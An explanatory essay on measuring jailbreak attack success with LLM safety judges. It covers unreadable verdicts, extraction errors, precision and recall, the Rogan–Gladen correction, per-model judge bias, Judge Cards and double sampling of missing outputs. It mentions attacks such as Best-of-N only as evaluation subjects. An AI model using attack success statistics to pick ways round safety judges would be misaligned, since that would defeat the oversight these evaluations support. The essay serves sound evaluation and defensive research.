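The paper gives only the two middle figures, 7.6% and 26.6%, as the lower and upper ends of a range. But 7.6% is the rate under exclusion, not the lowest possible rate, and 26.6% leaves out the 55 dropped items and their 165 comparisons, which the paper's formal definition of the worst case includes. Putting them back gives 5% and 40%.

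The flip rate F then enters a *Policy Invariance Score*:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × F + 0.3 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × U)

D is the share of changed verdicts that go from UNSAFE to SAFE when the researchers deliberately make the policy more lenient. U is the share of all flips that happen on clear-cut cases after an equivalent rewording. A perfect judge scores 1, and negative results count as 0. Gemini has D = 1 and U = 0.293, so its score is 0.41 at a flip rate of 7.6%, 0.03 at 26.6%, and 0 at 40%.

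DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 0.28, within Gemini's range. DeepSeek is the least reliable judge if unreadable outputs are left out, but Gemini is if they count as flips. Leaving the dropped items aside, Gemini falls below DeepSeek if the verdict changed in about 60 of the 153 unreadable outputs. One passage in the appendix wrongly ranks Gemini last across the whole range, while a later one correctly states that last place depends on the rule.

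When Weng and colleagues ran the judges again with six repeats of each original prompt, Gemini scored between 0.20 and 0.49, so its score could still be above or below DeepSeek's 0.45. Under a second safety policy, Gemini scored between 0.45 and 0.65, which could place it anywhere from second to last among four judges.

The researchers argue that a judge is less reliable if it often fails to return a readable verdict. That is fair, but an unreadable output should not count as a flip, because Gemini may have reached the same verdict as before and left out a bracket. Reporting the flip rate for readable outputs alongside the share of outputs that were readable would distinguish changed verdicts from unreadable ones. The researchers have published every raw response, so someone could read the 153 outputs and count how many contain a different verdict.

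### Telling extraction errors from judge errors

Different judges can give very different rates even without a dispute over missing verdicts. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on 596 responses with human labels. *Precision* is the share of responses marked harmful that really are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches. Together with the number of harmful responses, they determine the attack success rate that each judge would report:

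| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

By the human labels, the rate was 45%. The classifier overstates it, and the three general chat models understate it, two of them severely.

The extraction rule may have contributed to the two Qwen models' low recall, though poor judgment is the obvious explanation. For the chat models, the program took the first token of the reply as the verdict, which should have been "Yes" or "No". Gao doesn't report how many replies began with something else. If the program counted those as "No", a judge that opened with "The response explains..." would lose correct "Yes" verdicts. Its recall would drop while its precision stayed high, as happened with the two Qwen models.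 Gao suggests that the wording of the prompt may also explain some of the low recall.

Reading a sample of raw outputs would separate extraction errors from the judge's own errors. A person first checks whether the program recorded the verdict that the judge wrote, and then whether that verdict was right. Suppose a sample contains 100 harmful responses. The judge calls 90 of them unsafe, and the program records 81 of those verdicts correctly, so the whole system has a recall of 81%. A better extraction rule could recover nine of the missed responses, but catching the other ten would require a better judge or prompt.

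*A Coin Flip for Safety* audits four safety judges and suggests that their errors come mainly from bad judgment. To check whether a badly chosen threshold was to blame, the researchers tried every threshold for the scores that one judge, JailJudge, gave to responses from Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the attack, a harmful response had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one, where 50% is guessing, so no threshold could make the verdicts reliable.

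Agreement between judges was a poor substitute for human labels. For several types of harmful request, the four judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct the attack success rate it reports. Gao suggests multiplying that rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 53% × 0.835 ≈ 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. Qwen2.5-7B mainly errs by missing harm, so its reported rate of 8% is already too low, and the correction lowers it further. Dividing by recall as well would fix this, but only on data similar to the data used to measure precision and recall.

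Precision in particular does not carry over to another benchmark, because it depends on how common harmful responses are. In Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless responses. On a benchmark where only 5% of responses are harmful, the same error rates would produce a reported attack success rate of about 20%. Multiplying that figure by the old precision to correct it would give 17%, more than three times the true rate.

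A correction from medical testing avoids this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*. It uses recall, also known as sensitivity, and *specificity*, the share of harmless responses that the judge passes:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The example classifier has a sensitivity of 0.974 and a specificity of about 0.84, so the corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.974 + 0.84 − 1), or about 5%.

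The formula can also correct for some extraction errors. If missing verdicts count as safe in both the human-labelled sample and the benchmark, the sensitivity measured on the sample already reflects the harmful responses missed this way. This works only if the program loses verdicts at the same rate in both. If the program excludes missing verdicts, the formula corrects the rate among the remaining items but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the excluded ones.

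Correcting the rate also takes many human labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 reports a rate of 30%, and about 200 labels give a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. But false alarms alone would produce a 30% rate for this judge, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval cannot extend below zero. If the same judge reported 50%, their formula would require about 900 labels. When harm is rare, most of the labels should go to harmless responses, because false alarms then cause most of the error.

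Correcting rates with too few labels can produce impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations, one specificity estimate was based on only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of customer transactions handled by agents, argues that when a judge catches very few failures, a reported failure rate of 0% gives no information about the true rate. This holds if the judge misses whole types of failure, but if it caught a random fifth of all failures, finding none in 1,000 items would still suggest a true rate below about 1.5%.

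### When error rates differ between models or attacks

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a new set of responses if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is harmful. Researchers could then measure a judge's errors once and reuse the result for every model. This condition often fails in safety tests, because attacks and models change the style of a response as well as its content.

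Suppose two attacks each succeed 10% of the time and the judge catches 90% of the successes. It wrongly flags 5% of the failed attempts from attack 1 but 25% of those from attack 2, whose responses look more alarming.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Reported rate | 13.5% | 31.5% |
| Corrected with the average false-alarm rate, 15% | −2% | 22% |
| Corrected with its own false-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |

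The shared correction widens a false gap of 18 points to 24, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here. A less accurate judge makes this number smaller and the distortion larger.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same effect in real data, though not on safety. Two judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 with the other. A shared correction increased these deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so readers would have had no warning that the order was wrong. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

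Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed most of the bias but left intervals about 100 points wide. Another method, which starts with the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts to refine them, ranked the models correctly but put Gemma's lead at about 14 points. Fiedler advises researchers to make weaker claims when a judge is this poor, instead of looking for a formula to correct the result.

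Human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that safety judges have the same problem. On the simplest attack, which sends the harmful request unchanged, the HarmBench judge correctly judged 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision also changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, went from the highest success rate to the lowest. Its many attempts give a judge many chances to label a harmless response as harmful.

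Even the corrected ranking is uncertain. Because people labelled only flagged responses, the audit measured the judge's precision but not its recall. If the judge missed more real successes for one attack than for another, comparing the corrected rates would still be unfair. It seems clear that false alarms were common, since the published counts imply that only 22% of the flagged responses were harmful. The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round.

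### What to disclose

Weng and colleagues propose a *Judge Card*, a standard list of facts to publish about a judge. It includes the model version and date, whether software enforced the output format, the parsing and retry rules, the number of unreadable outputs, and the results with those outputs excluded and in the worst case. The card describes a judge, but a safety benchmark also needs counts for each tested model, since models A and B had the same judge and very different coverage. Adapted in this way, an entry for model A might read:

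| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Name, version, date and full prompt |
| Output format | JSON requested in the prompt, no enforcement |
| Extraction rule | Reads the "verdict" field; code published |
| Retries | Up to two, for unreadable output or failed requests |
| Verdicts | 900 of 1,000 |
| Missing verdicts | 70 refusals, 20 truncated outputs, 10 failed requests |
| Default rule | Excluded from the main figure |
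| Unsafe rate | 10%, with bounds of 9% and 19% |

The original card does not list the causes of missing verdicts, but they help a reader decide which end of the range is more likely. The lower bound is also an addition, because the card's own range starts at the figure that excludes missing verdicts.

Most of this takes no extra work to collect. Inspect, for example, already counts unscored samples. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* goes further than most papers. It lists each parsing step, from removing code formatting to finding the first JSON object, and reports that coverage was complete for each combination of model and temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Readers can therefore rule out uneven coverage as the cause of a difference between models.

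Reports should give the judge's accuracy in the same place. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and measuring them separately for each tested model if the report compares models. Gao would add a test of whether harmless additions to the judged text change the verdict.

### Bounds that are too wide

Worst-case bounds can be very wide. If two models are each missing 10% of their verdicts, the difference between their rates can vary by 20 points, which is more than most real differences. The extremes are also implausible, because they require every missing response from one model to be unsafe and every one from the other to be safe. A researcher might reasonably object that such a range is uninformative and that publishing it would make a good benchmark look useless.

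A wide range is still informative, because it shows that the data alone cannot support the ranking. Researchers can then have people label a random sample of the missing cases. Similarly, when patients drop out of a medical study for reasons related to their health, researchers follow up some of those whose outcomes are missing. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) develops the statistics for this approach, using the long-term results of weight-loss surgery as an example.

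Suppose a person labels 30 of model A's 100 missing responses and finds 18 (60%) unsafe. The best estimate of model A's overall unsafe rate is then 15%. A standard 95% interval for the unsafe share of the missing responses runs from about 42% to 75%, which puts the overall rate between 13.2% and 16.5%. Labeling 30 responses narrows the range from 10 points to about 3, and the whole range is above model B's 12%.

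A small number of labels is enough because the missing responses make up a tenth of the total, so an error of 17 points in their unsafe share moves the overall rate by only 1.7 points. With 100 missing responses, a research team could label all of them and report a single rate instead of a range.

Each tested model needs its own random sample. If the causes differ, it is better to sample refusals and truncated outputs separately. A person can often read the judge's verdict from malformed JSON, but a refusal contains no verdict. The person then has to assess the judged text, which may be unpleasant or require expert knowledge.

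The final rate then combines a judge's verdicts with a person's. If the judge is stricter than the person, a model with many missing verdicts will look safer only because the person assessed more of its responses. To check for this, the same person should also label some responses that the judge assessed, without seeing its verdicts. Those labels can also be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
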